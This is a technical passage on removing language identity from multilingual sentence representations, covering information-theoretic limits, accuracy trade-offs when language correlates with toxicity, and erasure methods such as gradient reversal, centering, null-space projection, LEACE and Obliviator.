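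Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity closer to what most people care about. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but a reader without the key can't use it. They therefore measure information relative to a family V of classifiers:

I<sub>V</sub>(h → L) = H<sub>V</sub>(L) − H<sub>V</sub>(L|h)

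Here H<sub>V</sub>(L|h) is the lowest average loss that any classifier in the family V can achieve with the vector h, and H<sub>V</sub>(L) is the lowest it can achieve without it. If V contains every possible function, the difference between the two losses is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear classifiers, the difference can be zero even when a deep network can identify the language perfectly from the vector.

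For a limited family, data can support an upper limit. Xu and colleagues prove that an estimate from N examples is, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, within

4R + 2B · √(2 log(1/δ) / N)

of the true value. R measures how easily the family fits random noise, and B is the largest size a log-probability can have. The guarantee is loose. If no probability is below 0.001 and N is 100,000, the second term alone is 0.12 nats at 95% confidence. It also assumes that training has found the best classifier in the family. Logistic regression can do this for linear classifiers, but there is no such assurance for deep networks, as Akbari and colleagues' failed attackers show.

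A limit on what one family of classifiers can recover doesn't carry over to another family. On three standard fairness datasets, Xu and colleagues scrubbed representations against one type of neural network and found that the scrubbing generally worked against that type and failed against others. Results in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* also varied with the attacker. On one set of tweet representations after erasure, where chance was 50.1%, a deep network scored 52.9% and a classifier that copies the labels of the nearest training examples scored 57.3%.

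### When each score misleads

Accuracy can miss leakage when one language dominates. Suppose 90% of comments are in English and the rest are in Spanish. For half the comments, the vector implies a 2% chance of Spanish, and for the other half, an 18% chance. English is always the best guess, so the best possible attacker scores 90%, the same as without the vectors. The vectors still hold 0.04 nats of information about the language, which would show up as a lower cross-entropy loss than an attacker could achieve without them.

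An attacker's loss can understate leakage if the attacker is overconfident. An attacker that picks the right one of ten languages 40% of the time has clearly found information about language. But if it always gives its answer a probability of 99.9%, its average loss is about 5.5 nats, far above the 2.30 for guessing. Lowering its confidence to 40%, with the remainder shared equally among the other languages, reduces the loss to 1.99 and gives a lower bound of 0.31 nats. Researchers should make this adjustment on validation data before they compute the bound.

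Macro F1 is useful when accuracy would hide leakage in Dutch behind good results for English. But a very low score may mean only that the attacker predicts the same language for every input, as probably happened with multilingual BERT, so a report should also give how many different languages the attacker predicts.

When an attacker distinguishing two languages scores well below chance, swapping its answers would put it equally far above chance, so the low score is not evidence of especially thorough removal. *MANCE* (2026) therefore compares erasure methods by their distance from chance in either direction.

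A bad split can also cause such scores. Suppose translations have nearly identical vectors, and a sentence's English version is in the training set while its Spanish version is in the test set. A nearest-neighbour attacker will match the Spanish version to the English one and wrongly predict "English". All translations of a sentence therefore have to be on the same side of the split.

### What each result allows one to say

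| Result | Justified conclusion |
|---|---|
| The language head is at chance during training | That head failed; the language may still be easy to find |
| Linear attackers are at chance on new text | Linear classifiers trained on similar data find little or no language information |
| Linear, deep and kernel-based attackers are all at chance, and the same kinds succeed before scrubbing | These kinds of attacker find little or nothing with this much data; other attackers might |
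| Held-out loss is below H(L) by more than its sampling error | Language information remains, and the difference is a minimum |
| Held-out loss is at or above H(L) | The loss gives no information about how much remains |
| Attackers succeed on a random split but not on new authors or sources | They may have detected authors or sources; language leakage is unproven |
| Attackers succeed on new parallel translations | Topic is not the explanation; either language or signs of translation remain |
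| The score is well below chance | Something is wrong with the split or the attacker, or language information remains |

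## What is lost when language is correlated with what one wants to keep?

If a dataset has equal numbers of English and Spanish comments, and 80% of the English ones are toxic but only 20% of the Spanish ones, a toxic comment is four times as likely to be English as Spanish. An encoder then can't remove all information about language without also removing some information about toxicity. The same applies to the many other things that differ between the languages.

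### What a language label carries

A language head trains on a single label such as "Spanish", but many features of a text predict that label.

| Feature | Example | Which tasks need it |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Devanagari or Latin letters | Rarely any, though capital letters help a tagger find German nouns |
| Vocabulary | "dog" or "perro" | All, until the encoder has computed the meaning |
| Function words | "the" or "el" | Tagging and translation; toxicity mainly for words like "not" |
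| Word order | Adjectives after nouns in Spanish | Tagging and translation; toxicity when it matters who is insulting whom |
| Family resemblance | Endings shared by Spanish and Portuguese | Tagging and translation, especially for languages with little data |
| Topics of the corpus | Baseball in English, football in Spanish | None, but the task label may depend on the topic |

The language head uses whichever features predict the language label, and the reversed gradient pushes the encoder to remove them. The task loss counteracts this only for features that are useful for the task in languages with task labels.

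Toxicity sometimes depends on the language. "Negro" is the ordinary Spanish word for "black", but in English it is an outdated and often offensive word for a Black person. If an encoder represents the word identically in both languages, the toxicity probe will misclassify it in one of them.

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, tested which properties of text matter most inside Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They identified units (single neurons, or features that a second network had extracted from the neurons) that were active mainly for one language, then altered the text and identified the units again. When they rewrote Hindi and other languages in Latin letters, the two sets usually shared less than 30% of their combined units. The units for the rewritten text also had almost nothing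 in common with the English ones. Shuffling the words in each sentence changed the units much less, and the overlap was often above 70% for languages with a distinctive script, such as Thai and Korean.

Language identity includes more than script, since English and Spanish share a script. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) switched the output of Qwen 3.5-2B from English to Spanish by adding a single direction to its activations. Verma and colleagues also found that the units that survived the change of script carried the most information about a language's family, grammar and sounds. Removing script alone would therefore probably reduce a tagger's accuracy only a little, but removing the rest of language identity could reduce it a lot.

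Some units that identify a language are also needed to process it. Verma and colleagues switched off the units in Llama 3.2 1B that had marked Hindi both before and after shuffling. The model's perplexity on Hindi, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose to 2.8 times normal, compared with 1.06 times when they switched off a matched set of random units. For English, perplexity rose to only 1.12 times normal.

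### The highest accuracy that full removal allows

In the 80/20 example above, if h is independent of language, any toxicity classifier that uses only h flags the same share r of comments in both languages. A classifier that flags 50% of the English comments must miss at least 30%, because 80% are toxic. In general, its error rate is at least |0.8 − r| in English and |r − 0.2| in Spanish. Whatever r is,

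|0.8 − r| + |r − 0.2| ≥ 0.6

The average error rate is therefore at least 30%, so accuracy cannot exceed 70%, however good the encoder was before scrubbing. For the 2,000 comments described at the start, where 90% of those in one language and 10% of those in the other are toxic, the limit is 60%.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that if a classifier makes positive predictions at equal rates in two groups, its error rates in those groups add up to at least the difference between the groups' shares of positive labels. This holds for every training method, because the proof requires only those equal rates.

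An encoder can reach the 70% ceiling by outputting 1 for toxic English comments, 0 for harmless English comments, and 1 for every toxic Spanish comment and three quarters of the harmless Spanish ones. The output is 1 for 80% of comments in each language, so it contains no language information. A classifier that reads 1 as "toxic" is right about every English comment but only 40% of the Spanish ones.

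The damage remains when the same encoder processes better-balanced data. If half of the new comments in each language were toxic, the encoder would still confuse three quarters of the harmless Spanish comments with toxic ones. Accuracy would be 81%, even though a perfect toxicity classifier would reveal nothing about the language of these comments.

Keeping the true toxicity label in h lets an attacker partly recover the language. An attacker who guesses "English" for toxic comments and "Spanish" for harmless ones is right 80% of the time. The mutual information between the label and the language is 0.19 nats, out of a possible 0.69.

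Most real scrubbing falls between these extremes. Zhao and Gordon's rule extends to partial removal if one subtracts the total variation distance between the languages, which is the largest difference between them in the probability of any event in h. For two equally common languages, this distance is 2a − 1, where a is the accuracy of the best possible attacker. In the 80/20 example, the average error is at least 0.8 − a.

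| Best possible attacker's accuracy on language | Highest possible accuracy on toxicity |
|---|---|
| 50% | 70% |
| 60% | 80% |
| 70% | 90% |
| 80% or more | 100% |

Once the best attacker's accuracy is below 80%, each further point of reduction lowers the maximum possible task accuracy by a point. Task accuracy can also reveal leakage that attackers have missed. If a toxicity probe on a supposedly scrubbed representation is right 85% of the time on these data, someone can identify the language at least 65% of the time by guessing "English" whenever the probe predicts "toxic".

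### Who bears the errors

The rule sets a minimum for the sum of the English and Spanish error rates, but not how that sum is split between the two languages. When only English has labels, the task loss keeps the English error low, so the forced errors fall on Spanish. With perfect accuracy in English and complete removal, accuracy in Spanish is at most 40%, whereas calling every Spanish comment harmless would be right 80% of the time.

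Overall accuracy may hide this. If 90% of the comments were English, the same classifier would be right 94% of the time. Zhao and Gordon make the same point about minority groups.

An earlier paper applied this kind of argument to transfer between datasets. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved that the two error rates add up to at least

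½ · (d<sub>label</sub> − d<sub>h</sub>)²

if d<sub>label</sub> is at least as large as d<sub>h</sub>. These are the Jensen–Shannon distances, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the two datasets' label frequencies and between their representations. In the 80/20 example with complete removal, the sum is at least 0.139, which allows an accuracy of 93%. This limit is correct but much looser than the 70% one.

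The same paper shows that equal label frequencies do not guarantee good transfer. In its counterexample, as in the toy table of insults and greetings, the representations match perfectly, but every classifier's source and target error rates add up to 100%.

The paper also reports results for digit classifiers trained with gradient reversal on pairs of image collections with different digit frequencies. Accuracy on the unlabelled collection rose quickly, peaked in fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the labelled collection kept rising. One would expect this if matching the representations more closely forces more errors, but mismatched classes or unstable training could produce the same curve.

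A follow-up, *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020), calls such methods "fundamentally flawed" when label frequencies differ, which is too sweeping when the differences are small. If 50% of English comments and 48% of Spanish ones were toxic, a classifier could still reach 99% accuracy after language identity was fully removed.

### The least that complete erasure can remove

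A person sharing representations may not know what others will use them for, and may simply want to keep as much information as possible. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives a limit for this case. Write z for the scrubbed version of h. Because z is computed from h alone,

I(z; h) = I(z; L) + I(z; h | L)

Complete erasure makes the first term on the right zero, and the second can't exceed H(h|L), the uncertainty about h that remains once the language is known. So z can retain at most H(h|L) of the information in h.

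The paper assumes a finite number of possible vectors, none of which occurs in more than one group. The smallest possible loss of information is then H(L), or 0.69 nats for two equally common languages. This is a small part of the information in a sentence vector, but a toxicity label also contains at most 0.69 nats.

An erasure function can also keep as much information as possible and still lose the useful part. When each language's vectors have the same list of probabilities, the paper's function retains the most information possible by giving the same output to vectors that are equally common in their own languages. Suppose h records only language and toxicity, and 80% of English comments are toxic while 80% of Spanish comments are harmless. The function then gives toxic English comments and harmless Spanish comments the same vector. It retains the maximum of 0.50 nats, but a toxicity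 classifier shared by both languages can do no better than 50% accuracy.

Another mapping retains exactly as much information and allows the full 70%. It uses three values:

| Value of z | English comments | Spanish comments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (20% of each language) | Toxic | Toxic |
| 2 (60% of each language) | Toxic | Harmless |
| 3 (20% of each language) | Harmless | Harmless |

The amount of information retained therefore doesn't show how well a task will survive.

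When the correlation is weaker, it can be that little is lost. The paper erased religion from OpenAI embeddings of online comments and then used the embeddings to predict toxicity. The predictions depended less on religion, and their error rose only slightly.

### When the adversary uses task features

The limits above apply even to ideal erasure. A trained adversary can do worse, removing useful information while leaving language identity in place. *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) traces this to the use of a probe or adversary as a proxy for the concept.

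It is easy to see why a language probe would use toxicity if toxicity improved its accuracy. Kumar and colleagues prove that it may do so even when language features alone give 100% accuracy. Their proof concerns a maximum-margin classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. In this example, the first number represents toxicity and the second language:

| Text | Toxicity feature | Language feature |
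|---|---|---|
| English insult | 1 | 1 |
| Spanish greeting | −1 | −1 |
| English greeting | −1 | 3 |
| Spanish insult | 1 | −3 |

A probe that uses only the language feature identifies every text's language correctly, and the nearest texts are at a distance of 1 from its boundary. A probe that adds the two features outputs 2 for both English texts and −2 for both Spanish ones. It is also always correct, but all four texts are 1.41 from its boundary, so maximum-margin training selects it. If this probe were a reversed language head, its gradient would push the encoder to remove toxicity as strongly as language.

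This happens because the two texts nearest the original boundary, the English insult and the Spanish greeting, follow the correlation between language and toxicity. The other two are far enough from that boundary that the probe can use toxicity.

### A theorem about adversarial removal

Kumar and colleagues then consider an encoder whose frozen features are already separated into task features and concept features. A trainable linear layer combines them, and a linear task head and a linear adversary take its output. The ideal layer would use only the task features. They prove that there is another layer that still uses the concept features, gives the adversary exactly the same accuracy as the ideal layer does, and gives the task head a larger margin.

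To build it, they mix a little of the concept into the task score:

new score = α · (old score) + √(1 − α²) · (concept feature)

where α is slightly below 1. Suppose the borderline insults are English, with a score of 1, and the clear insults are Spanish, with a score of 3. Harmless comments follow the opposite pattern: borderline Spanish ones score −1 and clear English ones −3. The language feature is 1 for English and −1 for Spanish. With α = 0.9, the borderline insults move from 1 to 1.34 and the clear ones from 3 to 2.26, and the harmless comments move by the same amounts on the other side of zero. The task head has gained some room. No score has changed sign, so an adversary that predicts language from the sign is right just as often as before.

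In the second part of the theorem, the mixed layer also has a lower combined loss if the task and concept labels agree for the texts nearest the clean task boundary and the concept feature predicts the task label strongly enough for those texts. Training would then move away from the ideal layer even if it started there.

These assumptions are restrictive. Few real encoders keep language and meaning in separate features, and in the proof the representation shrinks to one number, of which the adversary can use only the sign. A deep language head that receives the whole vector could detect more. The maximum-margin loss is less restrictive than it seems, because logistic regression on separable data approaches the same solution with enough training. But the theorem doesn't establish that a full network trained with gradient reversal will behave this way.

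### Experiments at different levels of correlation

Kumar and colleagues tested this on four datasets without imposing the assumptions. For the three real datasets, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, an English encoder related to BERT. One task was to detect contradictions between sentences, with negation words as the unwanted concept. The other two were Elazar and Goldberg's tweet tasks, with gender and race as the unwanted concepts. The fourth dataset was artificial; its task was to detect number words, and the unwanted concept was sentence length. They tested values of κ, the share of examples in which the task label and the concept label agree, from 0.5 (no correlation) upwards.

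They measured how much a classifier depended on the concept by its accuracy on examples that break the correlation. In the toxicity project, these would be harmless English comments and toxic Spanish ones. If a classifier that ignores language gets 90% of them right and another gets 72% right, the second has a spuriousness score of 1 − 72/90 = 0.2.

For contradictions, adversarial training lowered this score at every κ but left it well above zero. The accuracy of a probe for negation fell only to about κ, as expected even if removal succeeds, because the task label alone predicts the concept with that accuracy. (For the same reason, the attacker in the 80/20 example stays at 80%.) Accuracy at that level therefore doesn't show whether the concept was removed. On the tweets, adversarial training did not reduce the score significantly.

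In their most worrying test, Kumar and colleagues started with a contradiction classifier that did not use the concept at all. They had trained it on examples with only one value of the concept, so using the concept could not improve its predictions during training. When they applied adversarial training to this classifier, its spuriousness score rose. On the artificial dataset, the score was zero after ordinary training and higher after adversarial training. They found a similar problem with null-space projection, which deletes the directions a probe uses.

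In the toxicity project, adding a reversed head as a precaution could therefore do harm. If the original classifier did not use language, the head could make it start doing so.

### Language information within each task label

An attacker's overall accuracy reflects both what the toxicity label reveals about the language and what h reveals about the language among comments with the same toxicity label. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* calls these imputation and conditional leakage, and proves that linear erasure cannot deal with both.

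The core of the argument fits the 80/20 example. Suppose toxic comments have the same average vector μ<sub>tox</sub> in both languages, and harmless comments have the same average μ<sub>harm</sub>. The English average is then 0.8μ<sub>tox</sub> + 0.2μ<sub>harm</sub> and the Spanish average is 0.2μ<sub>tox</sub> + 0.8μ<sub>harm</sub>. Their difference is

0.6 · (μ<sub>tox</sub> − μ<sub>harm</sub>)

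This difference must be zero to prevent a linear classifier from learning anything about the language, but then the classifier can't learn anything about toxicity either. A method that makes the overall averages equal and keeps information about toxicity must therefore make the languages' averages differ within at least one toxicity label.

Centering, which subtracts each language's average, can create a difference between languages among comments with the same label, even where none existed. Suppose h is 1 for toxic comments and −1 for harmless ones, and 80% of the English comments are toxic but only 20% of the Spanish ones. The average is then 0.6 in English and −0.6 in Spanish, so after centering, h for a toxic comment is 0.4 in English and 1.6 in Spanish.

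| Text | Before centering | After centering |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic English | 1 | 0.4 |
| Toxic Spanish | 1 | 1.6 |
| Harmless English | −1 | −1.6 |
| Harmless Spanish | −1 | −0.4 |

After centering, h averages zero in both languages, so a linear language classifier can do no better than a constant guess. But each of the four values of h now identifies the language exactly. Toxicity can still be read perfectly from h, and the 70% ceiling doesn't apply because h still depends on language. An encoder trained against a linear language head could reach the same solution.

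*Erasing the Wrong Thing* tested this with 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the unwanted attribute was a chest tube, a common treatment for the condition. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. The paper compared two versions of a linear erasure method, one that equalised the overall averages and one that equalised them separately within each diagnosis. The figures are AUROC scores, the probability that a random positive image ranks above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

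| | Before erasure | Overall erasure | Erasure within diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, all images | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

The true diagnosis alone predicts the tube with a score of 0.886. After overall erasure the attacker scored 0.804, so a standard audit would have found no leakage beyond what the diagnosis reveals. But among images with the same diagnosis, the attacker still scored 0.771. Overall erasure also made a linear classifier much worse at diagnosis. Erasing within each diagnosis avoided about three quarters of that loss and left nearly the same amount of leakage among images with the same diagnosis.

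A third method, which for two groups amounts to centering, made the tube easier to detect within a diagnosis than before any erasure. With a neural network as the attacker, the score rose by 0.07 to 0.14, depending on the encoder.

These results come from a single strongly correlated pair of labels, and each test set had only 34 images with a tube but no collapsed lung. The paper also tested 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, most of them weakly correlated. Erasing within task labels gave a clear benefit only for the strongly correlated pairs, and for the most weakly correlated pairs it reduced accuracy slightly more than overall erasure did. Non-linear attackers could still recover the erased attribute after either kind of erasure.

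### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to remove the correlation before training. In the dataset of 2,000 comments, this could mean keeping 100 toxic and 100 harmless comments in each language and discarding the other 1,600. Alternatively, one can keep every comment and give more weight to the rarer combinations of language and toxicity, with a weight of 5 for each harmless English comment and 0.56 for each toxic one. Weighting wastes less data, but a few heavily weighted comments then dominate the result. An average estimated from the weighted data is about as precise as one from 720 equally weighted comments.

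Balancing raises the maximum possible accuracy because the languages now have equal shares of toxic comments. It works only for differences that someone has labelled. For example, balancing toxicity leaves topic as correlated with language as before. It also requires toxicity labels in Spanish.

Another option is to change what the language head predicts. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) train a separate adversary for each value of the task label in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*. In the toxicity project, one head would distinguish English from Spanish among toxic comments and another among harmless ones. Neither head can identify the language from a representation that contains only the true toxicity label. The encoder can therefore hide language without losing information about toxicity, and the lower limit on error falls to zero.

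Each head needs a loss that gives both languages equal weight. Otherwise, the head for toxic comments could be right 80% of the time by always predicting "English". The paper weights the task loss similarly, so that mistakes on rare labels count as much as those on common ones. On balanced data, the method gave a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy than its competitors. On an imbalanced dataset, it was the only one to equalise error rates between the groups, but it lost accuracy.

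Conditional heads leave language predictable from the task label. That is acceptable for testing whether a toxicity probe uses anything besides toxicity, but not for hiding the language altogether. Conditional heads also split the data into smaller groups. With 33 languages and 17 parts of speech, there would be 561 combinations, many of them rare. The heads need task labels in every language, too. A classifier trained on English could supply provisional Spanish labels, but its mistakes would probably be most common where Spanish differs from English, and the heads would be trained on those errors.

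Parallel data address several correlations at once. If every comment appears in both languages, topic and toxicity are distributed equally across the two languages, except where translation changes a comment's topic or toxicity. In a related approach, Kumar and colleagues recommend creating pairs of texts that differ only in the unwanted concept and training the encoder to represent both the same way. For language, each pair can be a text and its translation. This encourages the encoder to ignore language rather than to confuse a language head, so no such head is needed.

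The result depends on the translations. Large parallel collections such as parliamentary debates contain few insults, and machine translation may soften the insults it translates. Kumar and colleagues warn that paired examples remove only the aspects of a concept that they cover, so formal translations may remove little of the language information in slang.

Of these remedies, only parallel data suits a project that has labels only for English comments, because a translated comment can usually keep the original's label. But a project with good Spanish translations of its labelled comments can also train the toxicity classifier on them directly, so a reversed language head is worth using only if it improves on that simpler method.

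## Do other ways of erasing language work better?

Other methods work better against linear classifiers. LEACE, a formula published in 2023, removes everything that a linear classifier trained in the usual way could use, and it needs no adversary. Non-linear classifiers are harder to block. Two methods from 2026 hide gender and dialect from non-linear classifiers better than older methods do, but the papers that introduced them contain no tests on language identity.

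All of these methods can work on vectors from a frozen model, so nobody has to retrain the model itself.

### Centering

Libovický and colleagues compared gradient reversal with centering, which subtracts a language's average vector from each vector in that language. They assumed that a sentence's vector is the sum of a meaning part and a language part that is similar for all sentences in the language. Averaging the vectors of many sentences keeps what the sentences share, such as common function words, while their meanings largely cancel out. They estimated each average from about 100,000 Wikipedia sentences and needed no translations.

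The table shows their results for multilingual BERT. As before, a linear classifier identified the language from 73 options, and the retrieval task was to find a sentence's translation among 3,000 candidates.

| | Unchanged | Reversal | Centering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-pooled, language identification | 96.0% | 95.1% | 85.3% | 85.5% |
| Mean-pooled, retrieval | 77.6% | 75.5% | 83.8% | 82.8% |
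| [CLS], language identification | 93.5% | 79.6% | 86.7% | 33.7% |
| [CLS], retrieval | 63.9% | 54.9% | 68.4% | 68.6% |

Centering removed more language information than reversal did from mean-pooled vectors. It also improved retrieval, while reversal made it slightly worse. On [CLS] vectors, reversal removed more language information than centering but damaged retrieval. Centering the reversed model's [CLS] vectors then cut language identification to 33.7% and raised retrieval above its original level, so the two methods apparently removed different information.

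Even after centering, the distance between a sentence and its machine translation remained almost useless for judging the translation's quality, with a correlation of 0.005.

The main drawback of subtracting each language's average is that the user has to know the language of every text. A language-identification program can identify the language, but each mistake means subtracting the wrong average.

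### When every language has the same average

*LEACE* (2023), by Nora Belrose and colleagues, gives an exact condition for linear guardedness. Let L<sub>k</sub> be 1 for texts in language k and 0 for all others. Linear guardedness holds exactly when the covariance between h and every L<sub>k</sub> is zero. That covariance is

Cov(h, L<sub>k</sub>) = p<sub>k</sub> · (μ<sub>k</sub> − μ)

where p<sub>k</sub> is the share of texts in language k, μ<sub>k</sub> is their average vector and μ is the average over all texts. The condition therefore holds only if every language has the same average.

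If the average vector is the same for every language, no linear classifier can achieve a lower cross-entropy loss than the best constant guess. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the classifier's scores, so replacing each vector with the average for its language never raises the average loss. When those averages are equal, the classifier then gives every text the same answer, and a constant guess does at least as well. If the averages differ, a classifier can improve on the best constant guess by giving a small weight to the direction of the difference.

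A non-linear classifier can still tell two languages apart when their representations have the same average. Suppose h is a single number, equally likely to be −1 or +1 for English texts and −3 or +3 for Spanish texts. The average is zero for both languages, so logistic regression gives h no weight and is right half the time. A classifier that checks whether |h| is greater than 2 is always right.

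The same example shows that the theorem limits the loss but not the accuracy. A linear rule that labels a text Spanish whenever h is above 2 is right for 75% of texts. Logistic regression doesn't produce this rule, because the rule's loss on the Spanish texts at −3 would be too high.

The theorem implies that a fully trained linear classifier should fail on centered vectors. Centering static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of context, did lower accuracy over 44 languages from 99.5% to 2.3%, which is chance. But the classifier for multilingual BERT still reached 85.3% on centered, mean-pooled vectors. That classifier was linear, since its 56,000 parameters match 73 × 768 weights plus 73 constants.

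Libovický and colleagues do not explain why accuracy remained at 85.3%. Sampling error in the averages is far too small to be the cause. If all languages have the same bell-shaped spread, the error in averages from 100,000 sentences would raise accuracy only from 1.4% to about 1.7%. To reach 85%, each average would have to come from fewer than 100 sentences. More likely, the averages they subtracted differed slightly from the averages of the vectors the classifier received. For example, they may have averaged over all tokens, which gives long sentences more weight, or rescaled the vectors after centering, which could separate the averages again.

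### Deleting directions

Null-space projection, which Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, doesn't need the language of each new text. It starts by training a linear probe for language. If W is the matrix of the probe's weights and W<sup>+</sup> its pseudo-inverse, the method replaces each vector h with

(I − W<sup>+</sup>W) · h

The method deletes every direction that affects the probe's scores, then trains a new probe on what remains. It repeats these steps until a new probe does no better than chance.

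An example with two numbers per text, x and y, shows the drawback. Suppose x averages +1 in English and −1 in Spanish, and y averages 0 in both. Within each language, both numbers follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The best linear probe computes x − 0.8y, using y to cancel some of the noise in x, and identifies the language correctly 95% of the time. Deleting that direction leaves the two languages' averages 1.25 apart instead of 2, and a new probe is still right 68% of the time. Deleting the new probe's direction removes everything that is left, including y, which on its own carried no information about language.

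*It's not Greek to mBERT* (2020) used null-space projection to split each multilingual BERT vector into a part without the directions that encode language identity and a part with only those directions. The paper notes that the first part is free of language information only if that information lies in a linear subspace and the method finds all of it. *Towards Debiasing Translation Artifacts* (2022) applied the same method to a related label, whether a sentence is a translation or an original.

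Null-space projection can take many rounds to find the whole subspace that encodes language. In *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?*, a language classifier was still right 37–50% of the time after it had deleted 128 directions, while LEACE reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance by removing 12. Kumar and colleagues also showed that when a probe uses features other than the unwanted label, null-space projection may delete those features instead.

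R-LACE, which Ravfogel and colleagues published in 2022, fixes the number of directions in advance and looks for the best ones to delete:

max<sub>P</sub> min<sub>w</sub> loss(w; P · h)

Here P is a projection that deletes that many directions, and w is a linear classifier. This is the game behind gradient reversal, except that the encoder can only delete directions and the language head must be linear. The "R" in R-LACE stands for "relaxed", because the method lets P shrink directions partially during training and rounds P to a full deletion at the end. In the two-number example, the best P deletes x and keeps y, but R-LACE still has to find it by adversarial training.

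### LEACE

LEACE replaces the search with a formula. Among all affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) that give every language the same average, it selects the one that moves the vectors least, as measured by the mean squared distance. With Σ for the covariance between h and the language labels, the result is

h′ = h − W<sup>+</sup>(WΣ)(WΣ)<sup>+</sup>W · (h − μ)

W is now a whitening matrix, which rescales the vectors so that all directions have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated. The formula whitens the vectors, deletes the directions in which the languages' averages differ, and reverses the whitening. For K languages there are at most K − 1 such directions, so erasing the distinctions among 33 languages removes at most 32 of the 768 dimensions in multilingual BERT's vectors.

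In the example, LEACE keeps y and replaces x with 0.8y, the best estimate of x from y when the language is unknown. This keeps the part of x that is unrelated to language. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that a common way of steering language models, which deletes the direction between two groups' averages, is a special case of LEACE. The two methods are the same when the numbers in the vector are uncorrelated and each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In the example, x and y are correlated, so simple deletion removes more information than necessary.

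Someone who knows the language of each text can make an even smaller change. All languages must end up with a common average m. Moving language k's average from μ<sub>k</sub> to m changes its vectors by a mean squared distance of at least |μ<sub>k</sub> − m|², and shifting them all by the same amount achieves this minimum. The weighted total over languages is smallest when m is the overall average, which gives

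h′ = h − μ<sub>k</sub> + μ

LEACE with known labels is therefore the same as centering by language, except that it also adds the same vector μ to every text. The table compares the methods on the two-number example.

| Method | Result for a text (x, y) | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Null-space projection, two rounds | (0, 0) | 3.00 |
| Deleting the direction between the averages (ideal R-LACE) | (0, y) | 2.00 |
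| LEACE | (0.8y, y) | 1.36 |
| Centering | (x − 1, y) in English, (x + 1, y) in Spanish | 1.00 |

EleutherAI, the non-profit laboratory that developed this version, warns in *Oracle LEACE* that making the smallest change can increase the information available to non-linear classifiers, because the change depends on the label. The chest X-ray experiment showed this effect. EleutherAI recommends ordinary LEACE for anyone who plans to train a deep network on the result.

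### Linear erasure applied to language

*The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) tested LEACE on embeddings of German and French summaries of Swiss court rulings. Before erasure, the vectors formed two clusters, one for each language, along the direction in which they varied most. After erasure, the clusters overlapped. Erasure also never made the results worse when embeddings were used to find translations, which agrees with Libovický and colleagues' finding that centering improves retrieval.

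The paper suggests that LEACE helps most when language dominates the variation between vectors, as it did here. A simpler option in that case is to delete the main direction of variation. *The Medium Is Not the Message* also tested this, but the gains were less consistent, and performance on a general text-embedding benchmark fell sharply.

Deleting the main direction is risky because language may not be there, as Holmström and colleagues found for the middle layers of several models. In *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching*, Goncharov, Kondusov and Zaytsev (2025) did find language there at the last layer of two small models, where a classifier using only the main direction distinguished pairs of languages with 96–100% accuracy. They used this direction to stop models from switching language in the middle of a text. Most of their best settings pushed the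 model towards English by reversing and enlarging a vector's component along the direction, rather than erasing it by setting it to zero. For English and Hindi in one model, the best setting enlarged the component without reversing it, which they took as a sign that the main direction there was not language.

*Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* (2026) used LEACE to separate language from content in vectors from Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. It treated the LEACE output as the language-agnostic part of a vector and the part LEACE removed as the language-specific part. It fitted LEACE on parallel sentences, so topic can't contribute to the differences between the languages' average vectors.

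### What linear erasure leaves for other attackers

LEACE can leave most of a label readable. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* applied it to 300-number vectors of tweets, each labelled with the writer's race based on dialect. LEACE removed one dimension, and an attacker's accuracy at predicting race fell only from 88.0% to 84.5%, with chance at 50%. The attacker was presumably non-linear, since a linear one should have failed. The description length of the labels rose by 40%, so race was harder to learn from the vectors but still present in them.

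In the same test, two older non-linear methods, FaRM and KRaM, lowered the attacker's accuracy to 53.7%, close to chance. But when Akbari and colleagues tested such methods on BERT representations with stronger attackers, the best older method for each dataset still let them predict gender or race 8 to 14 points above chance.

### Obliviator

Akbari and colleagues' own method, Obliviator, minimises the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of dependence. Covariance detects only linear relationships, whereas HSIC adds up the squared covariances between many smooth functions of the vector and functions of the label. In the example with English texts at ±1 and Spanish ones at ±3, h does not covary with language but h² does, so HSIC would detect the dependence. With a suitable choice of functions, HSIC is zero only if the vector and the label are independent.

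Obliviator works in rounds, each with two steps:

1. It trains a small network to lower the HSIC between its output and the unwanted label. The loss also rewards a high HSIC between the output and the original vectors, and with the task labels if there are any.
2. It looks for functions of the output that preserve as much of this wanted information as possible and have zero covariance with the unwanted label. Their values become the input for the next round.

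The rounds matter. When Akbari and colleagues trained a single network without them, gender accuracy fell at first and then levelled off above chance.

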